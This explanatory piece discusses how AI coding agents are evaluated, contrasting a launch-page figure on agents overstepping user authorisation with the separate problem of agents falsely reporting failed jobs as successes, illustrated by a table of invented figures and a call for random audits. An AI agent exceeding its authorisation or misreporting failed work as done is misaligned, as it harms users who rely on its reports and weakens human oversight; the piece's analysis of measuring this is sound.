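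OpenAI's launch page, *GPT‑6 Astra*, reports that in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, the new model overstepped what the user authorised in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards. This figure measures the agent's conduct rather than the truth of its messages. An agent can stay within its task, do the work badly and still report that all went well, so a customer shouldn't treat the figure as a general sign of dependability.

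A coding agent, for example, may report success when it has failed. Kaddour and colleagues found that agents greatly overestimate their chances when someone asks for a forecast, but a forecast isn't the same as a message at the end of a job saying that the work is done. Two different rates describe such messages, and people easily confuse them. Suppose, with invented figures, that two agents each do 100 jobs:

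| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failed jobs | 20 | 4 |
| Failures it admits | 5 | 1 |
| Failures it reports as successes | 15 | 3 |
| Share of failures it hides | 75% | 75% |
| Share of its "success" reports that are false | 16% | 3% |

The agents admit the same share of their failures, yet a report of success from agent B deserves much more trust. A developer who wants to train a more honest agent should look at the 75%, while a user deciding whether to check the work needs the share of success reports that are false, 16% or 3%. But a user who finds one false report in every 33 will probably stop checking sooner than one who finds one in every six, and will then miss the few that remain.

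To calculate both rates, companies would have to check a random sample of finished jobs, including those that nobody complained about. Complaints alone give too low a count, because a user who believes a false report of success won't complain until the software breaks, and perhaps not even then.
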